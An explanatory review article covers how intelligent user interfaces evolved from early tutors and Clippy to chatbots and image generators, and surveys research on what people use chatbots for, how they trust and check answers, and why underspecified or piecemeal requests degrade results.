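# How people use chatbots and image generators, and when they should trust them

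## What is an intelligent user interface, and what changed with language models?

A user interface is the part of a computer system that a person sees and operates, such as the screen, buttons and text box. An intelligent user interface uses artificial intelligence to interpret what the user wants or to adapt to the user. The best-known examples today are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer typed or spoken requests, and image generators, which turn a description into a picture. Researchers in the field were already building programs that hold a dialogue with a learner by 1970, and they have argued ever since about how much such programs should do without being asked.

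Maybury and Wahlster gave an early definition in *Intelligent User Interfaces* (1998). They called an interface intelligent if it uses explicit models of the user, the task, the subject matter and the conversation so far to make the interaction more efficient and natural. A "model" here is something like a running record of what this particular user knows and is trying to do. They contrasted such interfaces with ordinary ones made of windows, icons, menus and a pointer, and expected the intelligent ones to handle vague or incomplete input and to finish tasks that the user hands over.

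In practice, researchers used "intelligent" far more loosely. Völkel, Schneegass and colleagues (2020), in *What is "Intelligent" in Intelligent User Interfaces?*, searched 1,111 papers from the field's main conference for "intelligent" and related words. Fewer than half the papers used the word in their text. Those that did applied it to 522 different things, four in five of them only once. Automation, adaptation and interaction were recurring ideas, but the word had no agreed meaning. The label has since broadened further. ACM IUI's *Call for Papers* for the 2027 conference lists chatbots, image generation and prompt engineering among its topics, along with trust and reliance.

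### Tutors, coaches and a paperclip

The first programs of this kind were tutors. SCHOLAR, which Carbonell introduced in 1970, held typed conversations about South American geography. *The Effectiveness of an Interactive Map Display in Tutoring Geography* (Collins, Adams and Pew, 1976) describes how the program stored geography as a network of linked facts, which it used to ask questions, mark replies and answer the student's own questions. When a student included Lima in a list of three Brazilian cities, SCHOLAR accepted the other two and added that Lima is in Peru. When a student asked where the capital of Venezuela was, Caracas blinked on the map. Eighteen students tried the program with an interactive map, a labelled paper map and an unlabelled one, and learned significantly more with the interactive map. SCHOLAR covered a very narrow subject, but its answers came from stored facts and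 written rules, so a programmer could trace a wrong answer to its source.

WEST had a harder task because its student was playing a game. Burton and Brown (1979), in *An investigation of computer coaching for informal learning activities*, built it as a coach for an arithmetic board game in which each player combines three numbers into an expression and moves the resulting number of spaces. Test questions would have spoiled the fun, so the coach had to infer a player's weaknesses from the moves alone. It compared each move with the better ones an expert program would have considered, and noted which skills those required. If a missed move needed both subtraction and a shortcut, there was no way to tell which the player had overlooked, so the coach counted the miss against both skills and relied on a pattern emerging over later moves. Because this evidence was noisy, Burton and Brown designed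 the coach to give advice only on skills in which the player was weak, and never on two consecutive moves.

Microsoft faced the same problem in office software. In *Lumiere Project*, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz describes a prototype, begun in 1993, that tracked what a user did in Excel and estimated how likely each kind of help was to be useful and how likely the user was to welcome an interruption at that moment. A small window appeared only when the second estimate passed a threshold, which the user could adjust with a slider. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and disappeared.

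The Office Assistant in Office 97, best known as the animated paperclip Clippy, kept only part of this. It used the probabilistic methods when the user asked for help, but simpler rules determined when the character popped up with tips. Horvitz writes that the researchers had feared these tips would distract people. He is not a neutral source, since Microsoft left out his own method, and he reports no trial comparing the two. Still, Burton and Brown had designed around the same problem eighteen years earlier, that a helper that interrupts on weak evidence is a nuisance even when its advice is good.

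### Control or delegation

By 1997 the question had become whether software should act on a user's behalf at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two conference debates on this question between Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people select things by pointing, every action is quick and reversible, and the result appears immediately. One of his examples, FilmFinder, plotted films by year and popularity and let the viewer filter them with sliders. His main concern was responsibility. He argued that people are willing to answer for the outcome when they can see what is happening and predict what their next click will do.

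Maes replied that this suits trained users and well-organized data. She argued that the Web was too large and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen, that most of its users had no training, and that people had more and more to keep track of. They would eventually have to delegate, as they do to a car mechanic. Her software agents learned a person's preferences and acted while the person did something else. One of them sold second-hand CDs. The owner might set an asking price of $12, a floor of $9 and a deadline of two months, and the program would negotiate with buyers.

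The two disagreed less than the title of the debate suggests. Maes called the approaches complementary and said delegation works only if users understand what an agent does and never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive methods, which he could accept below the surface of the interface if the surface stayed predictable.

Shneiderman's best evidence for caution was an accident with his autofocus camera. Someone at the debate took pictures with it, and almost all of them came out blurred because the photographer did not know that the camera focuses on a narrow area in the centre of the frame. The camera focused automatically, but its user still needed to know how it did so. Shneiderman also said that interaction in natural language had not been a success, and he could name the commercial products that had disappeared. He was right about those products, but his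 judgement of natural language interaction has aged badly.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a way to combine the two. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program may take the next step. Most of the paper's twelve principles concern what a program should do when it can only guess the user's goal. Horvitz illustrated them with LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

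The rule behind the choice between acting and waiting is short. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *b* be what the user gains if the program acts when the action is wanted, and *c* what the user loses if it acts when the action is unwanted, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is better on average when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, that is, when *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

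Suppose opening a calendar window the user doesn't need wastes half as much time as opening a needed one saves. The program should then open the window whenever *p*, the probability that it has guessed correctly what the user wants, exceeds one third. If sending an invitation to the wrong person does nine times as much harm as a correct invitation does good, *p* must exceed 90% before the program sends one. A guess with a 50% chance of being right would therefore justify opening the window but not sending the invitation.

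Horvitz also wanted a program to do less when it had less information. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. The user could tell from the form of the response how precise the guess was.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot consists of a language model and the software around it. The language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text, and it produces an answer piece by piece from its input. The user's input, called the prompt, contains words and often images or files.

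The company's software puts hidden instructions in front of the user's prompt. These may set the tone, list what to refuse and give today's date. The software also adds the conversation so far and, in some products, notes saved from earlier conversations. The model uses all of this text to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Many current models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, and the user sees only a summary of it or none of it.

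This procedure explains much of what puzzles users. The combined text has a maximum length, called the context window, so in a long conversation the system may drop or summarize the earliest messages. An instruction from the first message can then stop working without any notice on the screen. The picking also usually involves chance, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes a date or recommendation does too.

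A model's training also ends at some point, so it has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. Many chatbots therefore have tools, most commonly web search. The model writes a search request, the software runs it and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. An answer about today's train times may come from a page from this morning or from training text that is years old. The two answers can read exactly alike, though a chatbot that has searched will often show links.

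The basic procedure has no step that checks whether a sentence is true. Training makes true statements more likely than false ones on many subjects, but the model generates both in the same way. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination, a misleading term because it suggests that the program has malfunctioned.

### How an image generator produces a picture

Many image generators work by diffusion. In training, the program learns from captioned pictures how to remove random speckle from an image. To make a new picture, it starts from pure speckle and removes a little at a time, using the prompt at each step to steer the image towards what the prompt describes. Other generators build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds text.

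The starting speckle is random, and different speckle leads to a different picture. Some tools let the user fix the starting speckle with a number called a seed and so get nearly the same image again. When someone asks a chatbot for a picture, a language model may first expand the short request into a long description that the user doesn't see, and the picture is then made from that description.

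An image generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. If a user asks for "a kitchen", the picture may also include a window, a time of day and a style of cupboard that the prompt didn't specify. The user can see at a glance if the cupboards aren't what they wanted, but if a picture of a real cathedral has one tower too many, only someone who knows the building or looks it up will notice.

### From menus to an empty box

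A program's menus list what it can do. Someone who has never sorted a spreadsheet can open the menus, find the word "Sort" and try it, and the menus leave out commands the program lacks. A chatbot's text box shows at most a few sample prompts. It accepts any request, so users have to work out for themselves what is worth asking. Some products now bring back buttons and sliders, placed around the text box.

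The larger change is that a program's limits are now harder to see. A student who asked SCHOLAR about cookery would have seen that it couldn't help. If the same student asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru and then for the bus times in a small village, both replies may come in equally polished paragraphs, though the first is almost certainly right and the second may be invented. Chatbots refuse some requests and sometimes say they lack the information, but they answer nearly everything else in the same fluent style. A chatbot can hedge its wording, but the form of its answer doesn't have to change with the odds of being right, as LookOut's calendar view did.

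In *Exploring user interaction challenges with large language models*, Gentile argues that people take an authoritative tone as a sign of authority, and that a standing notice that the tool "may occasionally be incorrect" is too vague to help. He wants the interface to state plainly which jobs the tool suits and which it does not. His essay reasons from earlier research on automation and reports no new experiment, so it gives reason to suspect the effect but does not measure its size.

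Chatbots have also changed the problem of initiative. WEST and the Office Assistant had to guess when to speak, but a chatbot mostly waits for a request. The difficulty now comes after the answer, when the user has to decide what to do with it. Agents, which are models that take actions through software, bring back the problem of when to step in. Users can now delegate tasks to software, as Maes wanted, on a scale that neither debater described, but largely without the visible workings that both thought users would need.

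### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose Anna plans to visit a museum on Monday and asks a chatbot whether it will be open. The chatbot answers that it will.

Trust is Anna's attitude toward the chatbot, specifically how far she expects it to help her when she cannot be sure of the outcome. Reliance is her behavior, such as getting on the train without checking the answer further. Trustworthiness is how well the chatbot actually handles questions of this kind. For opening hours, it may be high when web search is on and much lower when it is off.

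Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each vary without the others. Anna may distrust chatbots and still act on an answer by getting on the train, because she is late and has no time to look further. She may trust this chatbot and still check the museum's website, because the journey takes three hours. Her trust may also stay the same if someone switches off the chatbot's web search, which can make its answers less reliable. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show what people do with answers, and neither trust nor reliance shows whether the answers are trustworthy.

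People can rely on a model too much or too little. If Anna travels to the museum and it is closed, she has followed a wrong answer. If it is open and she stays at home because she never believes chatbots, she has rejected a correct one and will probably never find out. Over-reliance means following a model more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants, and under-reliance means following it less than that. Researchers have several formal measures of each. Checking the website is verification, which means testing the answer against something other than the model's own output.

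Anna would find this easier if the chatbot showed how likely its answer was to be right. Such a figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are correct. About nine in ten answers marked "90% sure" should be correct. LookOut also depended on calibration, because a 90% threshold doesn't protect users if the program's 90% guesses are right only half the time. People can be well or badly calibrated too, and Anna's certainty as she boards the train may or may not match how often the chatbot is right.

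## What do people do with chatbots?

Anna's question about opening hours is an ordinary one, since Americans who use chatbots use them most often to look things up. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Of these, 49% used chatbots, and about half of the users did so at least once a day. *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over.

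The survey also asked users whether they ever turned to a chatbot for particular purposes:

| Purpose | Chatbot users | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 63% | 38% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
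| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

Pew invites people to its panel and weights their answers to match the adult population, so these figures are a fair guide to how many Americans use chatbots for each purpose. They still depend on people's memories and on who agrees to take part. The response rate was 3% after accounting for everyone who declined to join the panel, left it or skipped this survey. Pew also asked whether people had "ever" used a chatbot for each purpose, so someone who once asked about a rash counts the same as someone who asks about their health every night.

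### Asking, doing and expressing

Conversation logs show how often people make each kind of request. Most recent studies of logs borrow their categories from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, who analysed ChatGPT messages in 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* called their work the largest study of consumer use to date. The researchers divided messages into asking, doing and expressing. A user who wants information or advice is asking, and one who wants the model to produce something, such as an email or code, is doing. Expressing covers messages that make neither request, such as a greeting or a remark about a bad day.

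Asking was the most common of the three. This matters for trust because users can judge a drafted email by reading it, but usually can't judge an answer about a medicine that way.

Surveys and logs can give very different impressions of how common a use is. A fifth of the chatbot users Pew surveyed said they sought emotional support from one, yet Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of messages as about companionship or social and emotional issues. Both figures can be right if many people seek this support occasionally.

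OpenAI's newer data show consumers moving from writing towards advice. Practical advice now leads with 28.1% of requests, while coding help has shrunk to 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). People seek information in about one message in five, roughly the same share as writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Even at work, Americans now use ChatGPT most for making decisions, which accounts for 21.6% of their work requests (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*).

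The fall in work requests doesn't necessarily mean that people use AI less for work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) explains that its figures cover only individual plans, from Free to Pro. When an employee switches from a personal account to one their employer pays for, they drop out of the data, so the work share falls even if they use ChatGPT for work as much as before. The share also falls when programmers move to a separate coding tool.

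### Claude's users

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has a more technical set of users. In the June report of its regular Economic Index series, Anthropic (2026) classed about 35% of Claude conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Weekend conversations were less often about business letters and slide decks and more often about emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Recipe requests peaked at 6 p.m., at 2.3 times their average rate.

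Anthropic also sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Work conversations most often ended in a document or report (20%). Personal conversations most often ended in an explanation (25%) or a recommendation (22%), which gave the user something to believe or act on, often with no draft to correct.

How much of the work people hand over to a chatbot depends on the product. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages in Claude's chat and in Cowork, its tool for longer tasks. In Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, the median session that produced such a piece contained only one human prompt.

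Tasks from computing and mathematical jobs make up roughly 30% of Claude use, while those jobs account for 4% of US employment. The mix of uses can change within a few months. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on winter break, and many new sign-ups had brought in more casual users.

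### Donated conversations

Outside researchers can't re-analyse the companies' conversations, so some ask users for their own records. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload their complete ChatGPT histories. The 202,590 conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Overall, work and coursework each made up about a fifth.

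The mix of topics in these conversations was much like OpenAI's global figures when sorted into the company's categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then used a program to group similar conversations without a fixed list of topics, which revealed local differences. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, health was the largest in India and Brazil, and current affairs was the second-largest in Nigeria. Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan, but OpenAI has no separate category for them.

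Expressing grew from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth in every country. Among 449 long-standing users, the share was 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three, so new users with different habits don't explain the rise.

One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all contained a request and few were purely emotional. One person listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another had paid an online seller who then stopped replying, and asked what to do next. So the growth doesn't seem to mean that people are confiding in ChatGPT instead of asking it things. The researchers defined "expressing" more narrowly than Chatterji and colleagues did, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

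The donors came from Clickworker, a site that offers small paid online jobs. Two thirds were men, the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil, and many were students. A sample with more office workers would probably have shown more use of chatbots for work.

A different sample can reverse these findings. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, classified 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users got free access to a chatbot in exchange for their transcripts. Most of these conversations fell under "doing", and most were work-related. Part of the difference arises because Ma and colleagues counted academic tasks as work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think the public collections over-represent technical users, whereas Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes them as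 skewed towards casual use.

The largest of the donated collections is American. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 adults in an opt-in panel had shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common of 28 subjects, but its share depends heavily on how conversations are counted. About 10.2% of conversations were mainly about health. The share was 22% when the researchers used a classifier to look for health in every conversation and included emotional support.

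### What users do after an answer

All these figures describe requests, but what people do with the replies matters more for trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message. The conversations came from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of chats that people had made public through share links.

A language model labelled the pairs. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and the model put each of these responses into one of three groups:

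- **Accepting** means carrying on without any visible objection.
- **Checking** means asking for a source, a reason or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"
- **Challenging** means calling the answer wrong or offering a correction.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers, but the rate varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had a rate above 70%. Conversations that began with a request for technical help or information were more than twice as likely to fall into that tenth as those that began with a request for writing. Biswas and Lin don't test why, but one plausible reason is that programmers can tell an answer failed when their code still crashes, whereas problems in a piece of writing are harder to notice.

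The answers gave users little to check. Biswas and Lin found broad appeals to authority, such as references to research or experts, in 31.9% of the 368,644 answers, but an explicit web address in only 1.33%. The 31.9% is probably too high, because their detector searched for set phrases and only 67% of its hits were correct in a small sample they checked by hand. Applying that rate lowers the figure to about 21%, though the detector may also have missed some appeals. The 1.33% may understate how often users saw links, because it counts only web addresses preserved in the saved records. In the records of Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source attached, and some of those may have shown links on screen. Even at 21%, answers with appeals to authority outnumber those with web addresses in the records by about 16 to 1.

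The wording of an answer was only weakly related to how the user responded. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. The opening topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation were better predictors of what the user would do, but predictions based on them were still only modestly better than chance.

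### What a log leaves out

Suppose Anna reads in a chatbot's answer that the museum is open, looks at the museum's website in another window, and then asks the chatbot about tickets. Biswas and Lin's method would label her as accepting the answer, although she checked it. If the website listed the museum as closed and she told the chatbot so, the method would label her as challenging the answer, but the log still wouldn't show where she had looked. If she left for the museum without replying, the study would leave out her exchange, because it includes only answers that got a reply.

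The records don't include clicks on links, searches elsewhere or what users privately believed. A user who didn't question an answer therefore didn't necessarily trust it, and 28.7% is not the share of all answers that people check. Checking an answer in the chat also doesn't verify it, because a question like "Are you sure?" goes back to the same model. A user who challenges an answer may also be wrong.

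The labels were only partly validated. One person reviewed 200 of the model's "checking" labels and 200 of its "challenging" labels and agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed. The samples are also self-selected. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, warns that WildChat and ShareChat reflect how people gained access to a chatbot or chose to publish a chat, so neither represents AI users in general.

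Results from the Rutgers panel look very different. Only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of those conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. In 80% of the cases where they disputed an answer, they mostly asserted a view they already held. These figures cover whole conversations about politics, while Biswas and Lin counted individual answers, on any subject, that had received a reply. The two studies don't contradict each other, but the contrast shows that much of what Biswas and Lin call scrutiny may not be requests for evidence.

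### What users complain about

Dissatisfied users may leave without complaining to the chatbot, so complaints are easier to find on public forums. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Among posts asking for help, the share that asked how to do something or requested guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that ChatGPT was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that users had formed firmer expectations, which ChatGPT then failed to meet.

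Many complaints were about losing something that had worked. OpenAI released its GPT-5 model on August 7, 2025, and removed the older GPT-4o, to which some users had become attached. Over the following week, 27.2% of the forum's 4,898 posts contained at least one of three complaints: frustration with or hatred of a product version (12.2% of posts), objections to the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control (11.3%), and missing or deleted conversations (7.6%). At least 30.5% of the complaining posts involved emotional support or attachment, although this use accounts for only about 2% of ChatGPT messages.

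Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, and people generally post about what surprises or upsets them. Complaints are especially likely to miss factual errors, because users don't complain about wrong answers they believe.

Other people have objections that keep them from using chatbots at all. In Pew's survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that non-users gave several major reasons: 60% cited lack of interest, 54% concern about their personal information, and 45% distrust of the answers' accuracy. About two thirds said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. The survey can't show how many non-users would have gotten good help from one.

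## Why is it hard to tell a model what you want?

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot to "plan a weekend in New York for two". It suggests a hotel, a steakhouse for Saturday lunch and a museum tour that she needs to book today. But her friend doesn't eat meat, Anna wanted a quiet place to sleep, and neither of them likes to commit to plans in advance. Anna mentioned none of this in her prompt, so the model filled in the missing details with plausible choices, just as an image generator chooses the cupboards when someone asks for a picture of a kitchen.

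Researchers call such a request underspecified because it leaves out information that a good answer depends on. Anna knew all three things and could have typed them in under a minute.

### From a wish to a prompt

When someone clicks "Bold" in a word processor, the designer can assume that they want bold text. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that chatbots remove this convenience. Users no longer have to find the right button, but they have to form a clear intention and put it into words. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that would produce a good result. The paper divides it into three gaps.

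The capability gap is the difficulty of setting a task that the model can carry out well. Anna may not know whether the chatbot can look up tonight's room prices or only name hotels from its training data. She also may not know what planning a weekend involves, because people often discover the steps of a job by doing it. People who explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich tend to skip steps that they would never skip while making one. Anna would see the compulsory fee on the payment page if she booked the hotel herself, but she has to think of it beforehand if she delegates the search.

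The instruction gap is the difficulty of finding words that produce the intended result. Anna might ask for a "relaxed" weekend and get a spa package, when she meant a late breakfast and two activities a day.

The intentionality gap arises when Anna hasn't worked out what she wants from the weekend, so she has nothing to judge the plan against. She can understand every line of it without knowing whether a better one was possible. Subramonyam and colleagues expect people in this position to rely too much on the model and fixate on its first suggestion. Anna might swap one restaurant for another without considering whether she would rather spend Saturday at the beach.

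This account is based on cognitive science and a close look at three existing interfaces. It doesn't measure how often each gap occurs or how serious its effects are, though *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core design challenge. It also doesn't imply that everyone should plan their prompts. If any decent itinerary will do, Anna saves effort by typing one line and seeing what comes back.

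### Keeping track of one's own goals

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the difficulty to metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. It compares prompting to managing a team, which requires knowing the goal, dividing the work into tasks others can carry out, and judging the results. People aren't conscious of much of what they know about their own work. For example, someone writing to a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without deciding to, but has to notice the habit before asking a chatbot to follow it.

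Anna can't tell from one disappointing answer what went wrong. If her prompt was vague, she should rewrite it. If the model is bad at planning trips, she needs another tool. If she was just unlucky, since the answers depend partly on chance, she should try the same prompt again.

In an early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked people without AI expertise to improve a chatbot by writing instructions for it. Their tool, BotDesigner, built chatbots on the older model GPT-3, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Tankelevitch and colleagues report that participants struggled to get started, drew confident conclusions from very few attempts, and expected the model to follow instructions as a person would. They stuck to socially appropriate phrasing and avoided more effective prompts even after the interviewer had demonstrated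 them.

Exact wording matters less with stronger models. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same instructions in their original form and reworded as bullet points. Three of the smaller models kept only 86% to 92% of their original score after the rewording, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost nothing.

Better models can't make up for missing facts so easily. *Substance Beats Style* examined how beginning programmers prompt models for code and found that the information in a prompt predicted success. A poor grasp of technical vocabulary was merely correlated with failure, and students got stuck making trivial edits. This suggests that adding "my friend is vegetarian" would help Anna more than clever phrasing.

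### What people leave unsaid

In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 12,000 conversations from WildChat to estimate how much people leave out of their requests. They treated each user's follow-up messages as evidence of what the first answer had lacked. If Anna asked for a hotel and then replied "somewhere quieter, please", that would count as an expectation of a quiet hotel. The conversations contained an average of 2.91 such expectations each.

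The researchers then gave six models only the opening request and asked them to predict what the user would expect. Even with ten guesses per request, the strongest model predicted only about 40% of the expectations. The models were better at predicting wishes about organization and presentation than at predicting practical needs.

Li, Wang and colleagues selected conversations rich in expectations, so these numbers don't describe chatbot use in general. A user who got a good answer and left would not appear in the data. The models were GPT-4o and five small open ones, and current models may well do better.

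The user may also not have had some of these expectations when typing the request. Anna might discover that she wants a quiet hotel only when the plan puts her next to Times Square. This is the intentionality gap again, and even a model that guesses well can't find that wish in her first prompt.

### When the details arrive one at a time

Laban and colleagues found that adding details as a conversation goes on can make a model's answers much worse. People may naturally do this, since they can't state everything at the start.

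The researchers took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each one into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, a program playing the user first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight. It then revealed the remaining facts, at most one per message. They ran every version ten times with each model, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

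Models scored an average of 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Putting the same pieces into a single list lowered scores by only about 5%, so most of the loss came from spreading them out. In a smaller test with two models, two messages were enough to cause the problem.

Most of the decline came from the models becoming less consistent. Their scores in their best runs fell by 16% on average, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. A model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in the next, given the same facts.

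Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had the necessary facts, made assumptions about the rest, and kept relying on these early answers after they received the facts. If Anna mentions her vegetarian friend in her third message, the model might still recommend the steakhouse and suggest the salad there. Models did not get comparably worse at translation when they received new sentences in batches, probably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones.

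Newer models have the same problem, though only some have it less badly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 627 instructions in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. Spreading the request over several messages lowered GPT-4o's score by 19.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the newer models, the score fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, but by 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small model Qwen3-14B. The drop varied by task and was smallest for summaries.

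To test whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble, they also replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 51% of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail. Some results would have changed on any rerun, but a control test on one small model found larger gains than rerunning alone produced. Earlier replies can therefore mislead a model, but they can also contain work it needs.

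Giving the model access to documents doesn't remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that performance fell with every search method it tested, and fell most with the method that had scored best on complete requests. Training looks more promising, since *Found in Conversation* (2026) used it to recover 75% to 100% of the lost performance on a mathematics task.

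Evidence on agents is harder to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the model that graded the answers had no access to evidence gathered for earlier requests, which may have made some later answers look unsupported.

A program played the user in the main experiments, so it is uncertain how much real users lose. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse, since people may never supply all the facts. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. Anna, by contrast, would presumably protest when she saw the steakhouse.

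Laban and colleagues tested GPT-4o on four tasks. It scored 59 when it got the facts one by one, 77 when the user restated them all at the end of the same conversation, and 91 when it got them in one list in a new conversation. If Anna's conversation has already gone wrong, she should therefore start a new chat and put all her requirements into one message. She can ask the model in the old chat to list everything she has told it, but she should read the list before pasting it, in case the model has included its own assumptions.

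### When the chatbot asks first

A chatbot can also ask for missing details before it answers, which may help prevent the premature drafts that cause trouble in long conversations. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which clarifying questions led to better documents, better results in preparing data, and answers that users found more helpful. Poor questions, however, made people's searches less successful.

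The researchers' own experiment examined how answering questions affects people. They recruited 180 people and gave each three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or planning a weekend in New York. A written brief set three firm requirements for each decision. For the New York weekend, the hotel had to cost less than $360 including compulsory fees but before tax, lunch had to be available at about 12:30 on Saturday, and the afternoon could not include anything that had to be booked and paid for in advance.

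Half the participants received an answer straight away, based on a preference that the researchers' software picked at random. The assistant first asked the other 90 two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted a quieter hotel with more character or a central one on a livelier street, and then followed their choices in its answer.

Each participant received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. Someone who wanted a quiet hotel might get a room at $315 plus a $25 fee, for a total of $340. In the faulty version, the room cost $339 plus a $45 fee, for a total of $384. Both versions described a quiet side street "with some character", so the faulty one still matched the person's preference. A participant could catch the error by adding the fee to the room price and checking the total against the brief.

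Planting the errors let the researchers know which answers were faulty. It also gave both groups the same number of errors, so a difference in acceptance couldn't come from one group getting more reliable answers. The researchers used broken requirements because factual errors were too hard to spot. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified the broken requirement and only one identified a factual error.

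| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the participant named the error | 38% | 30% |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for naming the error, so the evidence that the questions made people accept more faulty answers is stronger than the evidence that the questions made people overlook more errors. People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's.

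The questions made people more willing to accept both correct answers (up 15 percentage points) and faulty ones (up 13), but didn't clearly make them worse at telling the two apart. Part of the increase was a real benefit, because the answers fitted people's wishes better. Participants asked for a change on grounds of taste in 11% of cases after questions, compared with 19% without them.

People were most likely to accept errors in the parts of the plan that the assistant had asked about. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted an answer with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange may have made those parts feel settled, or that people relaxed when they saw their own preference in the text. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

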